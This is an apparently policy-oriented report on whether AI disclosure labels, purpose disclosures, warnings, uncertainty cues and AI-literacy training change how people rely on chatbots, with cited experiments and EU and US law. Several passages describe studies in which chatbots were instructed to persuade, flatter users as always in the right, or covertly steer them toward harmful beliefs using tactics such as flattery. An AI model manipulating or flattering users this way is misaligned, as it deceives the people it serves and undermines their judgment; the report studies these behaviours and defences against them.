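| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift towards the policy | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Knew afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Correctly recalled the disclosure | Not applicable | 97.8% | 79.1% |

#### How the equivalence test works

An ordinary significance test cannot show that the label made no difference, because a study that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test instead presumes a meaningful effect unless the data reject it. Before collecting data, the researchers decided to treat any effect between -3.7 and 3.7 points as practically zero. They then tested two hypotheses: that the label lowers persuasion by at least 3.7 points, and that it raises it by at least that much. If the data rejected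 both, they could conclude that the effect lies within the range. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits inside the range.

After adjustment for people's opinions before the chat, the label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08. This rules out a large benefit, but the label could still have reduced persuasion by nearly two points, roughly a sixth of the chatbot's effect.

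#### Why the label failed and the purpose disclosure worked

People learned almost nothing new from the label. In the group without one, 98% knew they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of that group falsely remembered seeing a label. Poor design can't explain the result, because nearly everyone in the second group recalled the label. The message passed the stages of being noticed and understood, but people had no reason to do anything differently.

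Most people did not already know the chatbot's instructions, and revealing them reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who were shown the instructions argued back more in their heads, rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt cooler towards the chatbot, though not significantly angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. The AI label alone did not make people judge the campaign more harshly.

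This is good evidence that disclosing purpose changes people's responses, but it doesn't show that they judged the policies better. The chatbot argued from evidence, and people who resisted it may have rejected sound arguments along with weak ones. A hospital that disclosed its chatbot's instruction to promote vaccination might make patients less likely to accept good advice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise a similar worry about governments that want to inform the public.

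The experiment has other limits. It tested the purpose, the method and the instruction to conceal together, so nobody can tell which of them caused the effect. It used one model, one style of persuasion and issues chosen because people had proved persuadable on them. Participants had to complete two rounds of chat, but in ordinary life a disclosure might make people close the window. The effect may also fade as people get used to such notices, and it depends on the operator describing its instructions honestly. The researchers therefore want purpose disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

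The null result for the label comes from a setting in which nearly everyone recognised the AI, so it may not apply to, for example, a patient who mistakes an automated reply for a nurse's and then learns the truth. Still, other evidence is consistent with it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a study in which dialogue changed people's minds about equally whether they believed their partner was AI or human. In the sycophancy experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a basic AI label also had no detectable effect.

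### The incentive to stay silent

A label that barely affects a chatbot's influence can still cost the person or firm that discloses. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments on people and organisations that admitted using AI in their work. More than 5,000 people took part, and in every experiment disclosure lowered trust in the discloser. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

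| Who disclosed | Who judged them | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|
| A professor who used AI for grading | Students | 16% |
| Firms that used AI in advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| Graphic designers | Clients | 20% |

Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people said they had used it only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. Trust also fell among evaluators who knew AI well, and regardless of whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a perceived lack of legitimacy, because people expect human effort in certain kinds of work and see using AI as a departure from the proper way of doing it.

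Other researchers have found a similar penalty, though not in every case. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people messages by different kinds of author and found that readers judged both AI-written and AI-assisted messages more harshly. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed account of how journalists had used AI. Some disclosures did not lower trust, and about two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version.

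Schilke and Reimann (2025) report in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that trust falls furthest when people stay silent about using AI and someone else exposes it. They conclude that being upfront may still be the better policy.

Staying silent about AI use loses less trust, on average, than disclosing it when q × E is less than D, where q is the probability of exposure, E is the trust lost on exposure, and D is the smaller amount lost by disclosing. Suppose disclosure would reduce clients' trust in a designer by 20% and exposure would reduce it by 30% (an invented figure). Silence would then lose less trust on average if the chance of exposure were below two in three.

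Readers alone are unlikely to detect AI use in written work reliably. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with expertise in machine learning to judge research abstracts, some of them written by a small language model. The readers were confident but could not reliably tell which abstracts the model had written, and their guesses still affected their ratings. A writer who uses no AI can therefore face part of the penalty for using it, while one who uses AI without disclosing it may avoid that penalty.

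Detection software might help people recognize AI. Akpinar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best detectors did only slightly better than chance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr screened their own participants with a newer detector that has reported error rates far below 1%. But such tools analyze text, and a patient who receives a two-line reply is unlikely to run it through one.

A hospital loses little by labelling an obviously automated chatbot, because its patients already know. Organisations are most tempted to stay silent when people would otherwise assume that a human wrote to them, which is also when they learn the most from a notice. This is an argument for making disclosure compulsory. On Schilke and Reimann's evidence, a legal duty cannot remove the loss of trust from disclosure, but it increases the penalty for being caught and binds competitors too, so a clinic that discloses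 does not lose patients to others that stay silent.

Utah's rule for ordinary businesses works poorly against this incentive because it requires disclosure only when a consumer asks. Article 50 works better, provided that authorities look for violations. They can act without waiting for a complaint, and they need to because people rarely complain about an AI they haven't noticed.

### Whether repeated reminders help companion users

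People who choose companion chatbots generally know that the chatbots are software, so reminders need a justification other than informing them. One possible justification is that users can come to feel and act as if a chatbot were a person despite knowing it is not. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of active users of the companion service Character.AI, found that people who confided more in companionship-oriented chats had lower well-being. Some described emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people, although many also reported less loneliness and better moods. The study recommends making explicit that the chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and cannot replace human care.

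The study did not test reminders, so its data do not show that telling people they are dealing with AI would help. It is also unclear whether confiding in a chatbot lowers well-being or unhappy people confide more.

In an opinion paper of February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argued against assuming that people benefit from being reminded they are talking to a chatbot. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their concern that compulsory reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. Someone who turns to a chatbot out of loneliness may take the reminder as confirmation that nobody is there. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, they suggest that the risk depends on the conversation and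 is lower in less emotional ones.

This is also a hypothesis. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, reports that the pair want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. A useful trial would randomly assign companion users to different reminders, or none, and track their distress, hours of use and contact with other people for several months. Until someone runs such a trial, there isn't enough evidence to say confidently whether reminders protect users or harm them.

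The disagreement matters for the law because the European Commission expects reminders in the same settings that worry Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, including conversations in which users may be in emotional distress. A fixed timer like California's three-hour clock is crude because it runs regardless of what the user is talking about, and a teenager who chats for two and a half hours at a time, several times a day, may never see the reminder. Advice to take a break might also work differently from a statement that the chatbot isn't human, since the advice interrupts the session and suggests something to do.

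California has since added stronger measures that do not rely on users drawing the right conclusion from a notice. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that a law signed in September 2026 will limit how long minors can talk to chatbots and require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

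### Disclosure that people are owed anyway

Operators may have reason to label AI even when the label doesn't change how people behave. The rights-based objection to proportionality suggests that people may be entitled to know whom or what they are dealing with, whatever they do with the knowledge. This entitlement supports at least three things that a person can do only with that information.

People need to know they are dealing with AI before they can consent to sharing information with it. A patient may be willing to describe an embarrassing symptom to a nurse but not to a commercial system, and can make that choice only if the notice appears before they type.

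A patient who believes that a nurse wrote a bad reply will complain about the nurse. If an AI system wrote it, the hospital may reprimand or retrain the nurse while the system repeats its mistake. The EU AI Act gives every affected person the right to complain to the authorities about a breach of the Act, but this right is of little use to people who don't know that AI was involved.

Some patients will want a human even if the AI is more accurate, and others will want one only for certain subjects.

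A notice can be useful without changing how the average patient behaves. If one patient in 200 asks for a nurse after reading it, an experiment on average attitudes would not detect the effect, but the notice would still have served its purpose for that patient.

Telling patients that they are dealing with AI may often give them no real choice. If the hospital offers no nurse, a patient who objects to AI can only leave, which is hardly consent. This is a good reason to add a way to reach a person, since a label alone is not enough. Disclosure may also frighten people away from accurate help. That is a real drawback, but it is hard to see how a hospital could be entitled to trust that depends on a patient's false belief about who is answering.

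If people are owed disclosure so that they can decide for themselves, they have at least as strong a claim to know when a system is meant to change their minds. Article 50 does not require that disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's political advertising law, which requires advertisements to be identifiable and to name their sponsors, as a possible model for rules on persuasive chatbots.

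### What should rise with risk

Telling people that they are dealing with AI takes one sentence, so an operator saves very little by doing it only in high-stakes uses. Sorting conversations into those that need a notice and those that don't could be more work than showing it in all of them. A better reason to omit a notice is that people already know. Whether they know depends on how human the system seems and who uses it, not on how much harm an error could do. The EU's exception for obvious AI and California's reasonable-person test both follow this reasoning, while Utah's test for licensed occupations ties the notice to the stakes.

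One argument for Utah's approach is that a consumer who sees a notice on every booking page may overlook it on the page that gives medical advice. But a more prominent notice for medical advice, with a plain one elsewhere, could equally address this problem.

Higher stakes justify adding to the basic notice by telling people what the system is for, offering a quick route to a person, and repeating the notice if testing shows that this helps. Even then, an operator should not treat the notice as protection against errors. Unless the operator has measured otherwise, its estimate of residual loss should assume that the notice prevents none. Nor should it drop another safeguard because the notice is there.

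The hospital should tell every patient who writes in that an AI system will answer and how to reach a nurse instead. This includes patients who ask about parking, since their next question may be about chest pain. The hospital should also tell patients if it has instructed the tool to discourage unnecessary visits. In the emergency department, a sign could explain that software helps rank patients and name the staff member who can review a case.

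## Warnings, uncertainty cues and interface friction

A patient who knows that AI wrote a reply still doesn't know whether the reply is wrong. Besides warnings, an operator can use uncertainty cues, which mark output that is more likely to be wrong, and friction, which makes people do some work before accepting an answer. Using stronger versions of these measures as the stakes rise makes sense only if they lead people to reject wrong output without also rejecting correct output.

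### Five designs, from least to most effort

| Design | What the user meets | What the user has to do | How it should prevent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | The same sentence with every answer | Read it | Reminds people to check |
| Specific warning | A message that names a failure, such as flattery | Look for that failure in the answer | Tells people what to look for |
| Marked uncertainty | Coloured words, or a confidence label | Interpret the mark and check the passage | Directs attention to likely errors |
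| Implicit answer | The reasoning without the conclusion | Work out the conclusion | Makes people follow the reasoning, where a mistake may show |
| Forced first answer | A question to answer before any advice appears | Do the whole task | Gives people their own answer to compare |

Using a standing disclaimer assumes that people can check an answer and only need a reminder to do so. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a disclaimer that told people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem.

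They also tested highlighting words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% as it wrote, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. These probabilities measure how strongly the model predicted each word, not how likely a statement is to be true. A model might split its probability between "begin" and "start", where the choice doesn't matter, yet give a high probability to a dangerous dose.

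Implicit answers and forced first answers are forms of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people's automatic acceptance of advice. If a triage tool listed a patient's worrying signs but left out the ranking, the nurse would have to think about the signs to rank the patient. If the tool asked for the nurse's ranking before showing its own, any disagreement would show that at least one ranking was wrong.

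### Measuring the effect on reliance

Bo and colleagues used the two-answer method described earlier and left out cases in which the advice matched the first answer. They counted advice as good only if following it would improve that answer. In their notation, PL and NS are the cases in which people followed and ignored good advice, and PS and NL are those in which they ignored and followed bad advice. Relative AI reliance is therefore PL / (PL + NS), and relative self-reliance is PS / (PS + NL). A ratio combines the two rates:

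**Appropriate reliance ratio = relative AI reliance / (1 − relative self-reliance)**

The ratio is the rate at which people follow good advice divided by the rate at which they follow bad advice. A ratio of 1 means they follow both equally often.

The triage nurse in the earlier example followed good advice in 12 of 30 cases and bad advice in 5 of 20, so the ratio is 0.4/0.25, or 1.6. Suppose a warning makes the nurse warier, so that they follow good advice in only 6 of the 30 cases and bad advice in 2 of the 20. The ratio rises to 0.2/0.1, or 2, even though the nurse now makes the right decision about the advice in only 24 of the 50 cases, down from 27. Greater suspicion of all advice can raise the ratio, so it needs to be read alongside the two rates.

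### A comparison of three designs

Bo and colleagues randomly assigned 400 people to receive advice from GPT-4o either plain, with a disclaimer, with highlighting, or with the answer left implicit. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, with a small bonus for accuracy. The advice on the logic questions was deliberately wrong about half the time.

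| Logic questions | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced over-reliance on the logic questions. People given these designs also followed good advice less often, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). The researchers made 36 such comparisons across the two tasks, so one or two would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, which weakens this evidence. None of the designs significantly changed how many of people's final answers were correct.

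The bean task needed a different measure because people can move part of the way towards advice. The weight of advice is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 300, reads advice of 500 and settles on 400 has a weight of 0.5. When any movement towards the advice counted as reliance, leaving out the final figure reduced reliance on bad advice from 85% to 57%, but also reduced reliance on good advice from 91% to 67%. Both changes were significant. No design, including the disclaimer, improved the ratio on this task.

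Bo and colleagues conclude that the designs mostly made people rely less on AI overall. On the logic task, people also gained more confidence, on average, after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and later experiments have mostly tested other kinds of warning. A newer model might not change how people respond to a given wrong answer, but it would be wrong less often, so general suspicion would lead people to reject more right answers. If a model were right in 900 of 1,000 disagreements with a person, and people behaved as they did on the logic questions, highlighting would stop them from accepting 18 wrong answers but lead them to reject 126 right ones. It would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the model were right in only half of the disagreements, highlighting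 would prevent slightly more errors than it caused.

The designs also differed in how long they took. On the bean task, people who had to work out the final figure spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their time on the question, as people who were given the figure. Highlighting also took significantly longer than plain advice, while the disclaimer added little time.

The experiment can't show what a forced first answer achieves, because everyone had to give one. It does show that a forced first answer isn't enough by itself, since people with plain advice still followed 56% of the bad advice on the logic questions. Other evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk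 of violence, in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

### A warning about flattery

A warning might work better if it named the failure people were about to encounter. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 2,610 people who had been in a personal conflict, recently or further in the past, such as one about excluding someone. Each person discussed the conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that was instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified.

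One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest banner identified the chatbot as AI, not human. Another added the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest included that warning and a statement that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives each banner's effect compared with no label, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), with 95% intervals in brackets. A helpful warning would make people less sure they were in the right and more willing to repair the conflict.

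| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's morals | Trust in its performance | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | No significant change | No significant change | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Flattery warning | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Flattery and harm warning | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

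Both explicit warnings also made the chatbot seem less objective and made people less likely to want to use it again. These effects are small. A fall of 0.18 standard deviations puts the average warned person at about the 43rd percentile of the unwarned group. No banner significantly changed people's belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the conflict.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between how people perceive AI and how it influences them, but the gap may be narrower than that suggests. They decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the intervals for both explicit warnings include a reduction of that size in people's belief that they were right. The estimated effect on that belief (−0.08 or −0.09) is also close to the effect on trust in the chatbot's performance (−0.11), although only the effect on trust was significant.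 The experiment therefore can't rule out a small benefit, but operators have no good reason to count on one.

The researchers offer three possible explanations. Flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, which the warnings didn't change. People may accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them. A warning may also give people a false sense that they understand the system, which could make them more willing to rely on it.

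### Warnings attached to particular messages

A banner leaves people to work out which of the chatbot's statements it applies to. Two later experiments attached warnings to individual messages instead, and in both, the warnings changed what people believed or did.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly trying to move them towards a harmful belief. After three turns, about half of them began to see tags on manipulative messages. Opening a tag highlighted the wording, named the tactic (such as flattery or an appeal to authority) and explained its possible hidden aim. On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the tags moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 3.3 points for people with them.

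This effect is much larger than the one Ibrahim and colleagues found, but the two experiments differ in several ways. The tags exposed the chatbot's hidden aims as well as its tactics, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had found that disclosing purpose reduces persuasion. The conversations also concerned statements that people already doubted or felt unsure about. People may find it easier to resist a new belief than to stop feeling justified in a quarrel.

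The warnings also drew on the plan the chatbot made for each tactic before writing, which no operator could do for somebody else's chatbot. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them. Every participant faced a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether false alarms would make people reject honest advice.

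*AI Watchdog* tested warnings triggered by a real classifier. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or introduced topics they hadn't raised. When the classifier detected this behaviour, an animated dog beside the chat barked and a prompt invited people to reconsider. People who could dismiss the prompt followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in a group without the dog.

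Another group had to type a reply to the prompt before continuing. They followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which did not differ significantly from the rate in either of the other groups. With only 30 people per group, the experiment can't establish that the extra friction made the warning less effective, but it provides no evidence that the friction helped.

The warnings seem to have changed people's choices without making them better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the warnings did not significantly change how often people flagged one. An operator that judged a warning by asking users whether they had noticed a problem could miss a real effect. It could also overestimate the effect of a warning like the flattery banner, which lowers trust but may not change behaviour.

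### Confidence labels and company chatbots

Much of the research on uncertainty cues measures what people think of an answer, which is weaker evidence than what they do with it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and most participants also saw an indicator of the chatbot's confidence or sources.

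People rated an answer's accuracy only 0.15 points higher on a five-point scale when it had a high-confidence indicator instead of a low-confidence one. The difference between their ratings of right and wrong answers was about the same. They rated wrong answers about 3.6 out of 5 on average, even though the wrong medical answer recommended a starting dose five times too high. Because they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, an incorrect indicator could easily mislead them.

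Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators worked less well for medical questions, where people say they need them most. The evidence for this is thin, because in their test of perceived accuracy, the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly between topics. If the pattern is real, it would be a serious problem for using stronger cues at higher stakes.

People also disagree about what confidence means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right, and others took it to mean that 85% of the answer was right. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked, so there was no need to check again. A cue that should prompt checking would make that person less likely to do it.

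Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer in their own name. They distinguish between a warning's effects on whether people suspect an answer, check it and rely on it. Most studies measure only reliance, so they can't show at which of these steps a warning failed. Few tested an organisation's own chatbot in real use, and the review draws mainly on studies of similar tasks.

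General warnings, which are among the easiest for an organisation to add, had the weakest and most mixed results. In one trial, medical students who read that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice no differently from students who saw no warning. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, helping people detect errors in three kinds of task. Sources can also help because they make an answer easier to check. Explanations alone led people to rely more on answers, whether they were right or wrong.

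Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organisation's marketing can undermine its disclaimer. Patients are unlikely to take a warning about possible mistakes seriously if the hospital advertises its chatbot as "clinically approved". A disclaimer also does not reliably protect the organisation from liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

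In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 invented conversations with a medical chatbot. Disclaimers had mixed associations with people's intention to seek a second opinion, but the conversations differed in other ways too, so the survey can't isolate the disclaimers' effect. It suggests that people need help judging a chatbot's medical advice, since 36% agreed with inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision.

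### What repetition does to a warning

Warnings can lose their effect through repetition, which psychologists call habituation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which habituation was slower when the warnings' appearance varied. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded warnings more when these interrupted another task, and much less when they arrived at a better moment. Approval prompts raise a similar problem.

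The experiments were too short to show how quickly the AI warnings described here would lose their effect. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study answered four questions, and those in *AI Watchdog* finished within about 40 minutes. Bo and colleagues doubt that their disclaimer would keep working in long-term use, and think it may suit new or occasional users best. A patient who writes to the hospital once a year might read the disclaimer every time, but a nurse who sees it 60 times a shift probably won't. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, found that a disclaimer's placement had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them.

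People will probably heed warnings for longer if the warnings appear only when something seems wrong and are usually right. In *AI Watchdog*, people who could dismiss the warnings received about 13 each, and about four of those were for messages with no scripted manipulation. That false alarm rate is tolerable, but the chatbot tried to manipulate people in 10 of its 28 messages. If only 2% of messages were manipulative and the classifier performed the same way, about 13 of every 14 warnings would be false alarms, and users would have good reason to ignore them.

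### How often chatbots give medical disclaimers

Operators can't assume that the model will supply a warning. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. An explicit statement that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice appeared in 26.3% of answers from the single 2022 model and 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models.

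The disclaimers were not more common where the risk was higher. Across all the models, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% about medication safety.

The results are very different when advice to see a doctor is also counted. Sharma and colleagues left it out, but Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) included it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. In July 2025 they put 227 questions from real patients to four models, and 97% of the 908 answers recommended seeing a professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse. More urgent questions received more urgent advice. All but 4 of the 160 answers to the most urgent questions recommended a consultation outright.

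Advice to see a doctor is probably more useful than a statement that the model isn't one, because it tells the patient what to do. But three of the four models gave this advice plainly even in most cases that the raters thought suitable for self-care or a delayed visit. Patients who are told to see a doctor about every rash may pay less attention to the same advice when they have chest pain.

Differences in definition don't explain all the variation. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* used a narrow definition much like Sharma and colleagues' and found disclaimers in 60% to 97% of answers about children's hip X-rays, depending on the model. The wording of the questions or the way researchers access the model may matter. All three studies used models from mid-2025 or earlier, so a hospital should test its own system on its own patients' questions and retest whenever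 the model changes.

### Whether higher tiers need stronger warnings

Stronger warnings would suit higher-risk tiers only if they increased users' rejection of wrong output much more than their rejection of correct output. This effect would have to last through months of use and hold in serious cases as well as trivial ones. Users would also need the time and information to check the output.

The evidence doesn't show that stronger warnings consistently work better. In Bo and colleagues' comparison, only the design that required the least effort from people improved appropriate reliance, and only on one task. Making people type a reply brought no clear benefit in *AI Watchdog*, and mentioning harm to relationships added little to Ibrahim and colleagues' flattery warning. Warnings that pointed to a particular message or a known weakness had more promising results. None of these experiments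 compared people's behavior under the same warning at low and high stakes.

Higher stakes do justify spending more time. In the earlier example of a payment system with a 2% error rate and $50,000 errors, a warning that raised the catch rate by ten percentage points would save an average of $100 a case, easily enough to pay for a minute of someone's attention. With a 5% error rate and $20 errors, the same improvement would save an average of ten cents a case.

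Even a well-funded operator can be short of staff time. If a nurse sees 60 patients in a shift and spends two minutes ranking each one before seeing the model's ranking, that takes two hours, during which other patients wait. The operator could require nurses to rank patients first only in a sample of cases, or only for the kinds of patient the model often gets wrong.

Higher stakes alone don't justify highlighting that leads people to reject good advice. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one both become ten times as harmful, highlighting still has to meet the same seven-to-one condition. The case for highlighting depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If a nurse doubts a correct "non-urgent" ranking, the patient gets an unnecessary second look, but a patient whose correct "urgent" ranking is doubted may die waiting.

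A general warning that the triage tool makes mistakes could therefore do harm by casting doubt on both rankings. A safer warning would appear only when the model ranks a patient as non-urgent despite a sign the model is known to underrate, and would name that sign so the nurse could check it quickly. The hospital should test the warning on both correct and incorrect rankings, and repeat the test after staff have used it for several months. Until it has those results, it should not assume that the warning prevents more errors than an AI notice does.

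## Educating users and training staff

If an AI triage tool tends to underrate a clinical sign, a warning about that sign helps only a nurse who knows how to check for it. Teaching can provide that knowledge in advance. People usually call the aim of such teaching "AI literacy", a term that covers at least three things.

### Three kinds of AI literacy

General knowledge is an understanding of how AI systems work and why they make mistakes. For example, a language model writes by predicting likely words, so it can produce fluent text that is false. Knowledge of a system's weak points is narrower. Users might learn, for instance, that a particular triage tool underrates heart attacks in patients without chest pain. To practice catching errors, people work through cases in which some of the output is wrong, decide what to reject, and then find out whether they were right.

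| Kind of literacy | What the triage nurse gains | What makes it out of date | Tier it could suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Awareness that a confident ranking can be wrong | Little, for several years | All tiers, and perhaps enough alone in the low tier |
| A system's weak points | A short list of patients whose rankings need a second look | A new model or a new group of patients | Medium and high |
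| Practice in catching errors | The skill of spotting a wrong ranking among many right ones | A new model, or months without practice | High |

An office worker who drafts parking notices with AI needs to know little more than that the draft may contain a wrong date. One general course can cover every tool in the hospital, so it costs very little per use. In the medium tier, where an error takes effort or money to repair, it is worth paying someone to test the tool and record where it fails. Practice is the most expensive kind of training because the hospital has to prepare cases, release nurses from the ward and repeat the exercise. It makes sense where an error could be disastrous and a nurse is in a position to stop it. Training also increases at higher levels under Canada's directive.

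### The EU's literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU AI Act applies to providers and operators at every level of risk. The original duty, quoted by the legal blog Data Protection Report (2025), applied from 2 February 2025 and required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else running AI systems for them. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, *AI Literacy*, organisations also had to consider what those people already knew, where they would use the system and whom it would affect.

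The Commission suggested that organisations start with a general understanding of AI and then ask what staff need to know about the risks of their particular systems, according to National Law Review. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, from interface, notes that the guidance prescribes no curriculum, assessment or certificate.

The 2026 amendment weakened the duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union said that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and especially burdened smaller ones. They still wanted literacy to be a priority regardless of legal duties and penalties, and called on the Commission and member states to offer training and materials. 9am.works, a business site, quotes an added sentence under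 which nobody has to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

The old wording of Article 4 let an authority ask whether the triage nurses knew enough, but the new wording lets it ask only whether the hospital took steps to help them learn. The change is defensible, since nobody had defined a sufficient level of knowledge, and a firm with ten employees could hardly have proved that it met one. But Article 4 now gives the hospital no reason to find out whether its course worked. From December 2027, the separate duty to arrange competent oversight of high-risk systems will partly fill this gap for a triage tool on the Annex III list.

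### What general lessons change

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested one of the easiest lessons for an organisation to give. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well. Pupils spent about four minutes on the longer text. Both groups then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them.

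| | Brief introduction | Literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the rise in rejecting right advice was statistically significant. Pupils who read the brief introduction correctly accepted or rejected the advice on an average of 5.0 puzzles out of eight, compared with 4.6 for those who read the literacy text. The literacy text seems to have made pupils more suspicious without improving their judgment. Taking longer to decide didn't clearly help either, because slower pupils accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice.

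The experiment is too small to rule out that such a lesson could reduce over-reliance. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The design may also have exaggerated the harm, since pupils who declined the advice could not select the same answer if they then worked it out themselves.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with better results. In one, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In the other, a short caution that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Blanchard and colleagues' review found descriptions of a system's weak points, like this caution, more useful than general warnings. But both experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may treat differently from ChatGPT.

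A more active lesson has also changed behaviour. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 American adults either watched a video about the history of AI or played the part of a language model in training. The players predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose between replies to earn a reward. They also wrote persuasive messages and saw how a model can use emotional appeals. Each participant then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no particular cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel.

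Compared with the video, the role-play reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (95% interval 4% to 65%). For example, if half of the video group were persuaded, about 37% of the role-play group would be. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so lower trust is unlikely to explain the difference.

It is less clear whether the players judged the requests better. They were less likely to give money to either the charity or the chatbot with no cause. Among those who gave, players gave more than video-watchers to the charity (about $72 against $63) and less to the other chatbot ($43 against $61). Players may therefore have distinguished somewhat between good and bad requests, but this comparison includes only the few people in each group who gave money.

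People also learn about chatbots without taking a course. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, showed them a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong, and let them search the web freely. When the chatbot was wrong, people who rated their own chatbot literacy higher were more likely to answer correctly, with odds about 50% higher for each standard deviation of literacy.

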